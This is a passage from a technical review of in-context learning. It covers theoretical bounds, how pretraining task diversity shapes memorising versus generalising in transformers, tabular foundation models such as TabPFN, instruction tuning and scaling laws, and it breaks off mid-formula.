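Kuwataka and Suzuki point out another limit of the softmax theorem, which guarantees a small error as d grows but not as the prompt gets longer with d fixed. The attention output also contains higher powers of βᵀx, which leave a bias that more examples do not remove. Updating the weights avoids this bias and allows the link to vary, but is no longer in-context learning in the strict sense. In their experiment with d = r = 4 and varying links, the error of an ordinary transformer stayed high as prompts grew, while the version with updates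 kept improving. However, the ordinary transformer was pretrained with a varying link and the other with a fixed one, so the updates may not explain the whole difference.

#### Are these amounts necessary?

The conditions in the table are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The theorem of Oh and colleagues requires on the order of d²² r^(9G) pretraining examples in total, compared with d^(2Q+1) r for Oko and colleagues, so it requires fewer only for link functions with an information exponent Q of at least 11. Oh and colleagues describe their requirement as an improvement because its exponents do not grow with Q. Their theorem also requires a sequence length that grows with the square of the number of tasks, which looks like an artifact of the proof.

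Simple counting suggests that much less data could be enough. A learner with unlimited computing power could estimate each task's direction separately from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, and r tasks would then span the subspace, which fewer than r cannot do. Part of the enormous gap between r tasks and d^(Q+1) r^Q tasks may come from training with a single gradient step, and Oko and colleagues conjecture that a different training procedure would need less data.

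It is also unclear whether Mamba needs less pretraining than a transformer. Oh and colleagues compared the two with r = 8 and d = 32. Cutting each pretraining sequence from 64 examples to 16 made the transformer much worse but barely affected Mamba. However, the test prompts had up to 40 examples, so the transformer may have done worse because the prompts were longer than any it had seen, not because it had too little data. When pretrained on 64-example sequences, both models had lower error than kernel regression that knew the true subspace, which is better evidence that they find each task's direction from the prompt.

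### Task families of finite dimension

Single-index tasks have an explicit formula, which Shi and colleagues replace with a condition on the whole family of tasks. For any distance ε, every task in the family must lie within ε of one of about ε^(−s) representative tasks, called *anchor functions*, where s is the family's dimension. Polynomials with a fixed number of bounded coefficients and neural networks of a fixed size with bounded weights satisfy this condition. The class of all smooth functions does not, because the number of anchor functions it needs grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

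The proof constructs a transformer with three blocks that carries out the following procedure:

1. Its weights store the values of the anchor functions at a grid of inputs.
2. It scores each anchor by how well it matches the examples in the prompt.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the prediction is the weighted average of the anchors' values near the query.

The examples in the prompt therefore only have to be enough to identify which anchors are close to the new task. Each score is an average over n examples, and the largest error in any score is about √(log(number of anchors)/n). For a family of dimension s, the logarithm is s log(1/ε), so s contributes a factor to the error but does not affect the exponent of n. For general smooth functions, the logarithm is a power of 1/ε that depends on the input dimension, so the exponent of n depends on it too.

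To separate anchors that are ε apart, the softmax has to magnify differences between scores by about 1/ε², which magnifies their errors too. The squared error is then of order ε² + ε^(−4)/n. The two terms balance at ε = n^(−1/6), where both equal n^(−1/3). For the empirical risk minimiser, the full bound is of order

n^(−1/3) + (n²/T)^(2/(q+2)), with q = s + 3d/a,

up to logarithms. Here d is the dimension of the set of inputs, and a, which is at most 1, is the smoothness of the tasks. All the dimensions are in the pretraining term. With s = 2, d = 5, a = 1 and prompts of 100 examples, bringing that term down to the prompt term of 0.22 takes about 20 billion sequences. For prompts of 1,000 examples, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁵.

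Shi and colleagues compare n^(−1/3) with the rate for general smooth functions, n^(−2a/(2a+d)), which is slower only when d is greater than 4a. This comparison favors their result because their outputs, like those of Shen and colleagues, have no noise. A fairer comparison is with copying the nearest example's output, which has a rate of n^(−2a/d). That rate is slower than n^(−1/3) only when d is greater than 6a, so with five inputs and a = 1, as in the example, copying the nearest example's output gives the better rate.

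The exponent 1/3 can probably be improved as well. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the tasks formed a two-dimensional family of quadratic polynomials. Once a model has learned that family, two noiseless examples would usually determine the task exactly.

### Fixed and learned features as task diversity varies

The prompt requirements of r^(4P) and r^(3G/2) come from models that apply their nonlinearity at different points. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare the two designs on identical data:

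- The *kernel learner* passes each input through a fixed nonlinear feature map and then applies linear attention.
- The *feature learner* applies linear attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function learned in pretraining.

In this comparison, the task directions can point anywhere in the d-dimensional space, but all tasks share a link function. This function must have a linear component so that the feature learner's attention can detect the direction. Pretraining uses a pool of K tasks.

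Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited sequences and tasks, the kernel learner needs on the order of d^k examples in its prompt to recover the degree-k part of the link, because it must estimate a weight for each of about d^k features of that degree. The feature learner needs only on the order of d examples for all degrees together, because it estimates the direction from the prompt and its output function supplies the shape of the link.

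Their main example has a quadratic link, with three quarters of the signal's variance in the linear part. For large d and prompts of 10d examples, their formulas give an error of 0.34 for the kernel learner and 0.14 for the feature learner. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

The amount of pretraining data the two learners need differs for a similar reason. The attention matrix has d² entries in the feature learner and D² in the kernel learner, where D is the number of features. For d = 32 and this link, D is 559, so the matrices have about 1,000 and 312,000 entries. Each learner's error peaks when the number of pretraining sequences is close to the number of entries in its attention matrix. Lu and colleagues found a similar peak for linear tasks.

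Gu and colleagues then trained both models on a pool of only 24 tasks, with 1,024 examples in every prompt:

| Sequences (T) | Learner | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With enough sequences, the kernel learner does better on tasks it has already seen, but its error on new tasks stays almost twice as high as the feature learner's. The 24 tasks cover at most 24 of the 559 directions in the kernel learner's feature space, compared with 24 of the 32 directions the feature learner has to cover. More sequences from the same tasks cannot cover the remaining directions. Even with unlimited sequences, the predicted error on new tasks is 0.67 for the kernel learner and 0.36 for the feature learner.

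Enlarging the pool removes the kernel learner's advantage on training tasks. On new tasks, when training and test prompts have equal length, the kernel learner does better than the feature learner only if T is small enough for the feature learner to be near its error peak. These predictions for limited data come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they closely match the simulations.

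The feature learner is more sensitive to prompt length than the kernel learner. Its output function is suited to how accurately it estimates the direction at the pretraining prompt length, so a longer test prompt can increase its error. A longer test prompt always reduces the kernel learner's error when tasks and sequences are unlimited.

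## Experiments that vary the number of distinct tasks

When pretraining reuses a pool of K tasks, a single linear attention layer learns only the directions in which those tasks vary. These directions are enough for new tasks once K exceeds d. A full transformer can instead store the training tasks themselves and look up the one that best fits the prompt.

To find out which it does, researchers train transformers on a fixed pool of tasks, as Lu and colleagues did, and compare the transformers' predictions with those of two Bayes predictors:

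- The *pool predictor* is the memoriser from the analysis of linear attention. Its prior is the K pool tasks, all equally likely, and it is optimal on prompts from the pool.
- The *population predictor* has the whole meta-distribution as its prior, and it is optimal on new tasks.

### A threshold in linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used this design for linear regression with eight inputs, up to 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance σ² of 0.25. Each task's coefficients are independent standard normal draws, so the population predictor is ridge regression. The pool predictor averages the K coefficient vectors, weighting each in proportion to exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the vector's sum of squared errors on the prompt's examples.

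Their main model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained on 128 million sequences. With pools of up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the pool predictor, doing very well on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, much faster than the pool predictor's error did.

Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping each pool of tasks fixed. The extra sequences brought the model closer to the pool predictor only when the pool was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, they brought its predictions closer to ridge regression, even though they came from the same tasks. Doubling the number of training steps had the same effect as doubling the number of sequences per step.

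The threshold depended on several features of the set-up:

- **Dimension.** In a larger model, with prompts of 2d examples and a constant signal-to-noise ratio, the threshold was about 16,000 tasks for d = 8, 33,000 for d = 16 and 66,000 for d = 32. That is roughly 2,000 tasks per input dimension.
- **Model size.** A four-layer model with half the width had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. Making this small model deeper or wider raised the threshold, while widening the main model had no effect.
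- **Regularisation.** Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate.

The effects of model size and weight decay both suggest that the more freely a model can fit its pool of pretraining tasks, the more tasks the pool must contain to prevent it from doing so.

### Why it helps to miss the training optimum

A model trained on unlimited sequences from a fixed pool would match the pool predictor at every value of K if it fully minimised its training loss. With large pools, however, the transformer's error on pool tasks stayed above the pool predictor's. Raventós and colleagues call this result "non-Bayesian" because the model departs from the Bayes predictor for its own training distribution.

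A rough calculation shows what the departure costs and what it gains. It uses their setting with eight inputs, a pool of 32,768 tasks and a prompt of 15 examples, and gives squared errors above the noise level:

| Method | Task from the pool | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Pool predictor | near 0 | about 0.9 |
| Ridge regression | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Fifteen examples are usually enough to pick out the right vector from the pool, so the pool predictor makes almost no error on familiar tasks. But a new task is typically at a squared distance of about 0.9 from the nearest vector in the pool, and the pool predictor cannot get much closer than that. Halving this squared distance takes 2^(d/2) times as many tasks, or 16 times as many in 8 dimensions and 65,536 times as many in 32. This explains why, in their experiments with about a million tasks, the pool predictor moved steadily away from ridge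 regression as the dimension rose from 8 to 32, while the transformer stayed equally close to it.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer might just be storing the pool imprecisely. They replaced each pool vector in the pool predictor with a narrow normal distribution centered on it, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor at intermediate pool sizes. They also tested the transformer on tasks midway between pairs of pool tasks. With 32 tasks in the pool, it did no better than the pool predictor on these tasks, but with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

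Bounds for the empirical risk minimiser are harder to apply to these results because they mostly assume a new task for every sequence. When the pool of tasks is fixed and the model class is large enough to contain the pool predictor, the exact minimiser's error approaches the 0.9 in the table as T grows. The low errors above the threshold must therefore come from some limit on the model or its training.

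### Does longer training undo the generalisation?

A model above the threshold might still memorise its pool if trained for long enough. However, when Raventós and colleagues trained the four-layer model on eight times as much data, its threshold did not move. Below the threshold, predictions on new tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, a pattern called *transient generalisation*. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the number of steps before predictions began to move away grew roughly as K^0.47. With larger pools, predictions were still approaching ridge regression when training ended after two million steps.

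Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute that the direction reverses above a threshold. They studied linear regression, a classification problem and an urn problem, in which each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls and the prompt is a list of draws. They placed each model on a scale from 0 (the population predictor) to 1 (the pool predictor):

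½ [1 + (distance to population predictor − distance to pool predictor) / (distance between the two)].

In the urn problem, models moved slowly up this scale during training even when the pool was large.

The conflict is less direct than it looks, partly because this evidence comes from urns rather than regression, and partly because the two groups measured different things. Suppose the two Bayes predictors are 1 apart. During training, a model's distance from the population predictor falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and its distance from the pool predictor falls from 1.05 to 1.00. The model has moved closer to the population predictor, as Raventós and colleagues found, but its position on the scale has risen from 0 to 0.01.

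#### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the drift as a competition between fit and simplicity. They describe a trained model as a weighted average of the two Bayes predictors. After s training steps, the log-odds of the pool predictor, which determine its weight, are

γ s^(1−α) A(K) − C(K).

A(K) is the pool predictor's advantage in average training loss, and C(K) is a penalty for its greater complexity. Each predictor's complexity is estimated as the smallest file size obtained by compressing the code and data it needs. The pool predictor's file must include all K tasks, so it grows with the pool, while the population predictor's does not. The constant α, between 0 and 1, allows for diminishing returns from training.

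Early in training, the first term is small and the penalty dominates, so the model generalises. As training continues, the advantage in loss accumulates until the two terms are equal, at

s* = [C(K)/(γA(K))]^(1/(1−α)).

After the crossover, the pool predictor has more than half the weight. If α were 1/2, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time to the crossover. Larger pools delay it because they raise the penalty and, by resembling the population more closely, shrink the advantage. In the experiments, the crossover time grew more than proportionally with K. Wurgaft and colleagues note that this time could become infinite if the advantage vanished.

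The formula has three fitted constants, including one that controls how strongly file size affects the penalty. It closely reproduced the transformers' behaviour, explaining on average 97 per cent of the variation in their predictions in linear regression. Transformers with wider feed-forward layers had a smaller fitted penalty and memorised more, which is consistent with the higher thresholds of larger models in the earlier experiments. The formula's main weakness is that it uses compressed file size to measure complexity, which may be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

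On this account, the threshold measured at a given training length is the pool size whose crossover time equals that length. Longer training raises the threshold, though perhaps slowly. If the crossover time grew as the cube of the pool size, eight times as much training would only double the threshold. Raventós and colleagues tested only pool sizes that were powers of two, so their longer runs rule out a fast increase but could have missed a slow one. A threshold such as 16,384 tasks means little without the number of training sequences.

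### Two critical numbers of tasks

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), suggests that time and capacity both matter, but for different pool sizes. Their tasks are ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and their model is a two-layer transformer. The population predictor here predicts the next state from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt. The pool predictor infers which of the K chains produced the prompt and uses that chain's transition probabilities.

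Gibson and colleagues traced information through the network and found a separate circuit for each method. The generalising circuit is an *induction head*, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what came next. The memorising circuit averages information about neighbouring states into a single vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer converts this vector into predictions. When the researchers replaced one sequence's vector with another's, the model predicted according to the other sequence's chain.

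**The lower critical number, about 94 chains,** depends on how fast the network forms an induction head relative to how fast it memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the size of the pool, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. The circuit that develops faster contributes more to the output, which weakens the training signal for the other. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on random initialisation. Of 64 otherwise similar runs, some formed the induction head early and others did not form it within 50,000 steps. Slowing only the induction head's learning roughly doubled the critical number. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

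**The upper critical number, about 7,000 chains,** seems to be a limit on the model's capacity to memorise. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, the model generalises first and memorises later. The time between the two grows roughly as (7,000 − K)^(−2), where K is the number of chains, so it is about four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500. Above 7,000, the model would generalise indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this number from smaller pools. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that a model memorises, gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector cut the limit by a factor of ten.

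The threshold in linear regression could be a capacity limit of this kind or a crossover that moves slowly with training. As expected of a capacity limit, it rose with the size of the small model and did not move with longer training. But those runs covered only an eightfold range of data, too little to rule out a slowly moving crossover.

### How much data specialising takes

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the amounts of data at which each method becomes available, without fitting any constants to transformers. Their tasks are K topics, each a random distribution over a vocabulary of V words, and every word in a document is an independent draw from the document's topic. This is the urn problem with words in place of coloured balls. The population predictor gives each word the probability

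(occurrences in the prompt + 1)/(n + V).

Both derivations use the standard result that a learner estimating p parameters from TN observations has an average logarithmic loss about p/(2TN) above the minimum.

- **Generalising.** The population predictor is a linear function of the word counts, up to normalisation. A learner that has to estimate this function has V² parameters, so its excess loss is V²/(2TN). The method becomes worthwhile when this is smaller than G, the average reduction in loss compared with giving every word the same probability. That takes about V²/(2NG) documents, whatever the number of topics.
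- **Specialising.** The K topics have K(V − 1) free probabilities, so the excess loss over the pool predictor is K(V − 1)/(2TN). This is small only when the total number of training words is well above KV.

With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, G is roughly 0.24, so generalising should begin at about 17 documents. Coming within 0.05 of the pool predictor's loss takes about 1,200 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles the 1,200 but leaves the 17 unchanged, so a more diverse pool widens the range in which the model generalises.

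One-layer transformers followed both predictions. Across different vocabularies and numbers of topics, the loss on training topics fell along a common curve when plotted against TN/(KV), and the loss on new topics rose when this ratio reached about 1. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something constrains the learner. They object to calling the later stage "memorising" because the model stores the topics, not the individual documents.

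The same counting helps to identify the constraint in the regression experiments. A pool of 32,768 tasks with eight coefficients each has 262,144 parameters, and 128 million sequences of 16 examples supply about 7,800 examples per parameter. The transformer had far more data than it needed to specialise, yet it still moved towards ridge regression. A shortage of data therefore does not explain the threshold, and the remaining possible explanations are the model's size and how it was trained. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best model size and training settings, whereas Raventós and colleagues mostly kept theirs fixed.

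In the training dynamics that Bai and Huang solved for linear attention, the model does not return to the training tasks in this way, because a single matrix cannot represent the pool predictor. They also measured how closely the learned matrix resembles a scaled identity matrix, the ideal solution for long prompts. The resemblance grew as they added prompts, each with its own task, and then levelled off.

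### Covering only part of the task space

A pool can be large and still contain only similar tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how much the tasks differ in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their tasks are linear functions of ten inputs whose coefficient vectors have length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. They trained transformers only on tasks within a given angle of one point, the pole, and tested them on tasks from the whole sphere.

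When the training tasks extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, models did well inside the training region and worse outside it. When they extended farther, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change occurred at about 135 degrees. Neither the number of layers (2, 3 or 10) nor the input dimension noticeably affected the angle at which this change occurred.

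These angles cover a larger share of the task space in high dimensions than in three, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. In three dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of the pole is 75 per cent of the sphere. In ten dimensions it is about 94 per cent, and the region within 135 degrees is more than 99 per cent.

The missing tasks are still far from any training task. For example, a task 175 degrees from the pole is 55 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree region. The Bayes predictor for the training region gives no weight to tasks outside it, so even with a long prompt it could do little better than using the nearest task on the edge, which gives a squared error of about 0.85. The transformer's error was far lower, again because it departed from the Bayes predictor for its training distribution. Models trained on a narrow region had lower errors than ordinary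 least squares on short prompts from that region.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the number of tasks together, from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and trained 480 models. They found three outcomes:

- With few tasks, models did badly on new tasks both inside and outside the training region.
- With many tasks from a narrow region, they did well on new tasks inside it only.
- With many tasks from a wide region, they did well everywhere.

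The boundary for doing well everywhere was diagonal, so within limits a wider region could make up for fewer tasks. The angle varies by problem. It was about 135 degrees for a classification task and 60 or 135 degrees for small neural networks, depending on how the researchers sampled the weights. Goddard and colleagues also cite work in which transformers failed on test tasks orthogonal to every training task.

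### Mixing families of tasks

Diversity can also mean different kinds of function, such as linear functions alongside quadratic ones. When a transformer learns such a family from scratch, its error often hardly changes for thousands of steps and then drops suddenly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that training on several families at once shortens this plateau. The table gives the average number of steps before the model left the plateau:

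| Families trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 13,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 6,100 | 7,600 | 16,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,900 | 5,300 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

In sparse parity, each input is a list of ten values of +1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The model has to infer from the prompt which two are multiplied.

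Every row used the same total number of sequences per step, so with six families, linear regression made up only a sixth of the sequences. The model left its plateau after about 1/28 as many linear-regression sequences as when it trained on that family alone. The size of the effect varies with the settings. In another experiment, where one of five families supplied half the sequences, the plateau for linear regression shortened only from 2,800 steps to 2,000.

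The plateau is shorter because gradient descent reaches a good solution more easily, not because less data is needed to determine one. Every family had an unlimited supply of new functions, so no model was short of tasks. A bound for the empirical risk minimiser does not depend on how long gradient descent takes to find it. A shorter plateau still saves sequences in practice, because each training step uses new ones.

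During the plateau, the model uses the prompt only to recognise the family, and then gives the best answer it can without working out the particular function. Kim, Kwon and colleagues think it still has to learn something common to all the families, which is easier to learn from several of them at once. When they trained a model on one family until it left the plateau and then switched to another, the second plateau was much shorter, which supports this explanation. They have not identified the common element, but it isn't just an induction head, because first training a model on a retrieval task that an induction head solves hardly helped. One exception to the overall pattern was a task based on random automata, whose plateau did not shorten when other families were added, although adding it shortened theirs.

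### What carries over from synthetic pools

With synthetic tasks, researchers can change K while holding everything else fixed, and can calculate both Bayes predictors exactly. They need both predictors to tell whether a model with high error on new tasks has memorised its pool or learned badly. In a small enough network, they can also intervene on one circuit, as Gibson and colleagues did, to test a cause directly.

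The critical numbers themselves do not transfer, even from one synthetic experiment to another, because they mark different events:

| Experiment | Critical number of tasks | What changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, four layers | 2,048 to 4,096 | More training brings the model closer to ridge regression |
| Raventós and colleagues, eight layers | 16,384 to 32,768 | The same |
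| Gibson and colleagues, lower number | about 94 | The model generalises before it memorises |
| Gibson and colleagues, upper number | about 7,000 (extrapolated) | The model never memorises |

There is no agreed value of K, the number of distinct tasks, for text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Translating French into English could count as one task or as a separate task for each style of document, and that choice could change K by orders of magnitude.

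Natural tasks also differ greatly in frequency, whereas these experiments use every task in the pool about equally often. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, a model can specialise only after seeing enough words about each topic. If this holds for uneven mixtures, a model could specialise in common tasks while using a general method for rare ones. No single value of K would then separate the two behaviours.

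## Evidence from language models and tabular models

There is no agreed count of the tasks in text, but tasks can be counted for one kind of system in use, the *tabular foundation model*. It fills in missing labels in a table, such as which patients will return to hospital, using the labelled rows as its prompt. Most such models learn from synthetic tables, so their developers write the meta-distribution as a program and know T, K and N.

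### Pretraining on synthetic tables

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the second version of TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind. To make a table, their program draws a random causal graph in which each node is a random function of its parents plus noise. For each row, it sends fresh random numbers through the graph. It uses some nodes as the input columns and another as the label. Every table has its own graph, so every pretraining sequence is a new task and K equals T.

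Each TabPFN model trained on about 130 million tables. The number of labelled rows per table varied uniformly up to 2,048, and another 128 rows served as queries. Most of the theorems score only one query per sequence, so TabPFN gets far more feedback from each task than the theorems assume.

The procedure otherwise follows the standard sampling model until the last step, when the model is tested on real tables. The Bayes gap on real tables therefore includes any error caused by differences between the program's tables and real ones, and pretraining on more tables from the same program can't remove that error.

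TabPFN evidently performed well despite the mismatch. On 29 real classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it averaged 0.939 on a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0. CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752 with default settings. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's accuracy with half as many labelled rows, so on these tables pretraining made up for about half the labelled data.

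### The number of tables and their variety

Later models have used both fewer and more tables. *TabICLv2* reports pretraining on about 35 million tables, compared with 83 million for its predecessor, TabICL. The new model still outperformed a tuned model from the TabPFN-2.5 generation on two large benchmarks. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a model called TabFM used hundreds of millions of tables.

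These counts are hard to reconcile with bounds based on the number of weights. The classifier in TabPFN's second version has 7 million weights, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. TabICLv2 has 28 million. Dividing the number of weights by the number of tables gives a crude estimation term of 0.05 for TabPFN's second version and 0.8 for TabICLv2, yet TabICLv2 is more accurate despite its worse ratio.

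The variety of the tables seems to matter more than their number within this range. *TabICLv2* trained variants of its model for 280,000 steps each, or about 18 million tables. The new architecture did worse than TabICL when trained on tables from the older TabICL generator, and its validation loss rose in the second half of training. When trained on the new generator's more varied tables, the older architecture only matched TabICL. More varied tables therefore helped only a model that could exploit them, and changing the generator had the largest effect of any component tested.

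The new generator combines eight kinds of random function. It also discards the tables on which a simple ensemble of decision trees can't beat a constant prediction, about 35 per cent of classification tables and 25 per cent of regression tables. The model would learn almost nothing from these tables, but they would count towards T.

Tasks are difficult to count when the data are real tables. Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, find that a relatively small amount of real data is enough for a model to generalise across domains. They conclude that generalisation depends on the number and quality of the tasks one can construct from a dataset. For example, a developer can treat any column as the label and any selection of the others as inputs. A table with 20 columns then yields over 10 million tasks, but they overlap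 heavily and are far from independent.

*Real-TabPFN* (2025) took TabPFN, which had been pretrained on synthetic tables, and continued its pretraining on real ones. The resulting model outperformed the original on 29 small datasets. One would expect this improvement if some of the original's error came from the mismatch between synthetic and real tables.

### How error falls with data and compute

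*TabDPT* (2024) fits a scaling law to models pretrained only on real tables. The law adds a term for the number of weights P and one for the number of table cells D to a constant:

error measure = E + A·P^(−0.42) + B·D^(−0.39).

Halving the data term takes about six times as many cells. The experiments covered models with 33,000 to 78 million weights and data with 52 million to 2 billion cells. From the smallest to the largest number of cells, the data term falls to about a quarter of its starting value.

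The law doesn't separate tasks from examples, because a cell count combines the number of tables with their length and width. The composition of the data also changed as the training sets grew. The smallest set had 104,000 rows of about 500 cells each, and the largest had 32 million rows of about 62 cells each, so the number of rows grew roughly 300-fold while the number of cells grew 38-fold.

*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* varies table size directly, in over 6,000 runs of a small model similar to TabPFN's second version. The best runs at each compute budget used tables with more rows and columns as the budget grew. Neither of two fixed limits (100 rows and 4 input columns, or 400 rows and 16 input columns) matched the results with unrestricted table sizes across all budgets.

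Runs with equal compute used similar amounts of data. By the paper's compute formula, a cell in a table of 1,200 rows takes about twice as much computation as one in a table of 100 rows, assuming the widest model, 16 input columns and labels on half the rows. The result is therefore relevant to how to divide a fixed number of examples into sequences, and it favours longer sequences as the budget grows.

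However, the larger pretraining tables were more like the test tables, which could explain their advantage without any general rule about how to allocate data. The synthetic test tables had 500 to 3,000 rows and 5 to 150 input columns, while the pretraining tables in the main search had at most 1,200 rows and 16 input columns. The models were also tiny, with at most about 554,000 weights.

The same runs show how far synthetic results carry over to real tables. The researchers fitted the law

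loss = A·C^(−α) + L₀

to the best runs with compute C of up to 10¹⁶ operations, then trained models with ten times as much. On synthetic tables, the predicted loss was 0.769 and the actual loss 0.770. On real tables, the law predicted 0.289, but the best run reached only 0.309.

The best use of compute also depended on the test. Adding weights was better for lowering loss on synthetic tables, while adding synthetic data was better for real tables. Choosing the best runs by their results on only a few real datasets overstated their performance on other datasets. This bias became negligible with 8 datasets for logarithmic loss and 20 for a ranking-based measure of accuracy.

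### Tables longer than those in pretraining

The first version of TabPFN was pretrained on tables with at most about 1,000 labelled rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger tables. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains this by splitting the error on a single task into variance and bias. The variance is how much the prediction changes from one random sample of n rows to another. The bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth.

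If the attention scores are bounded, each of the table's n rows gets a weight of order 1/n. The variance of the prediction then falls as 1/n, as it does for an average of n readings. This holds for any fixed bounded weights, so the model can benefit from long tables without being pretrained on them.

The bias is harder to eliminate. Nagler proves that it can vanish for a rich class of tasks only if the predictor becomes local, meaning that the labels of rows far from the query stop affecting the prediction as n grows. Ordinary softmax attention doesn't become local. It weights each row in proportion to the exponential of its score, so the ratio of a near row's weight to a far row's stays the same however many rows there are.

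A simulation with the first version of TabPFN was consistent with this. The data had two classes and five inputs, and the probability of one class followed a sine wave in the sum of the inputs. The variance fell as 1/n. The squared bias fell until n was about 1,000, roughly the number of rows in the longest pretraining table, and then levelled off. When the model was given only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

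Nagler treats the number of pretraining tables, T, as a minor issue. For a network of fixed size, the error in the fitted weights shrinks as 1/√T, and this error adds variance of order 1/T to the predictions. Nagler assumes that training reaches the optimum, but notes that large networks trained in a single pass never do.

*TabICLv2* changes the attention mechanism to handle long tables. If one relevant row has a score 5 higher than all the others, ordinary attention gives it a weight of 0.13 among 1,000 other rows but only 0.01 among 15,000. The new mechanism multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on log n, so the ratio of the relevant row's weight to any other row's grows as a power of n instead of staying fixed. In a toy problem with one relevant row and up to 15,000 distracting ones, a model pretrained only on tables of 1,024 rows kept perfect accuracy with this change and failed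 without it. The change also addresses the obstacle that Nagler identified, since the ratio between the weights of near and far rows can now grow with n.

The TabPFN family's supported table size has grown from 1,000 rows in the first version to 10,000, 100,000 and now a million. Larger tables remain a relative weakness. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark of varied real tables, but that ensembles of conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset still did best in three categories:

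- large tables;
- grouped data, where the queries come from a group with no labelled rows, such as a new hospital;
- temporal data, where the queries come from a later period than the labelled rows.

Grouped and temporal data violate the assumption that the query comes from the same distribution as the examples. But TabPFN-3.5's deficit on these data is partly due to table size, because the model matched the best methods on both types when Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows.

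### Instruction tuning

In language models, tasks are easiest to count during *instruction tuning*, a later stage of training on tasks with written instructions. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected over 1,600 such tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They tuned versions of the T5 language model on up to 757 of these tasks and tested them on 119 tasks from categories left out of training. Each training sequence contained a task definition, two worked examples and a query.

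Their "instance" is thus a whole sequence, so there are K tasks and T/K instances per task. They varied the two separately. Performance on new tasks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled, but it stopped improving beyond about 64 instances per task. This resembles the exact curves for linear attention, where more sequences from the same tasks can't supply the variety that new tasks would. They fixed the number of examples per prompt, N, at two, so the experiment didn't test longer prompts.

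In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) qualified the result. They tuned much larger models on up to 1,836 tasks and found that most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggest that the later tasks may have added little variety, or that tuning mostly teaches a model to express knowledge it gained in pretraining. The second explanation depends on existing knowledge, whereas the model in the theory starts with none. A few hundred tasks may therefore be enough to redirect abilities a model already has, but too few to create those abilities from scratch.

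*MachineLearningLM* (2025) continued the pretraining of a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on synthetic tabular tasks, then tested it on real ones written out as text. The extra training raised accuracy from 51.8 to 58.4 per cent with 8 examples in the prompt, and from 53.9 to 63.1 per cent with 16. Doubling the examples added 2.1 points for the original model and 4.7 for the new one, which suggests that the extra training taught it to make better use of a prompt. A random forest fitted to the same 16 examples scored 63.5 per cent.

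### Scaling laws that include the prompt

For general language models, researchers have fitted formulas to performance without trying to count tasks. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, model a score between 0 and 1 as

[1 − exp(−aC^α)] × [1 − exp(−bℓ^β)] × σ(L − ℓ),

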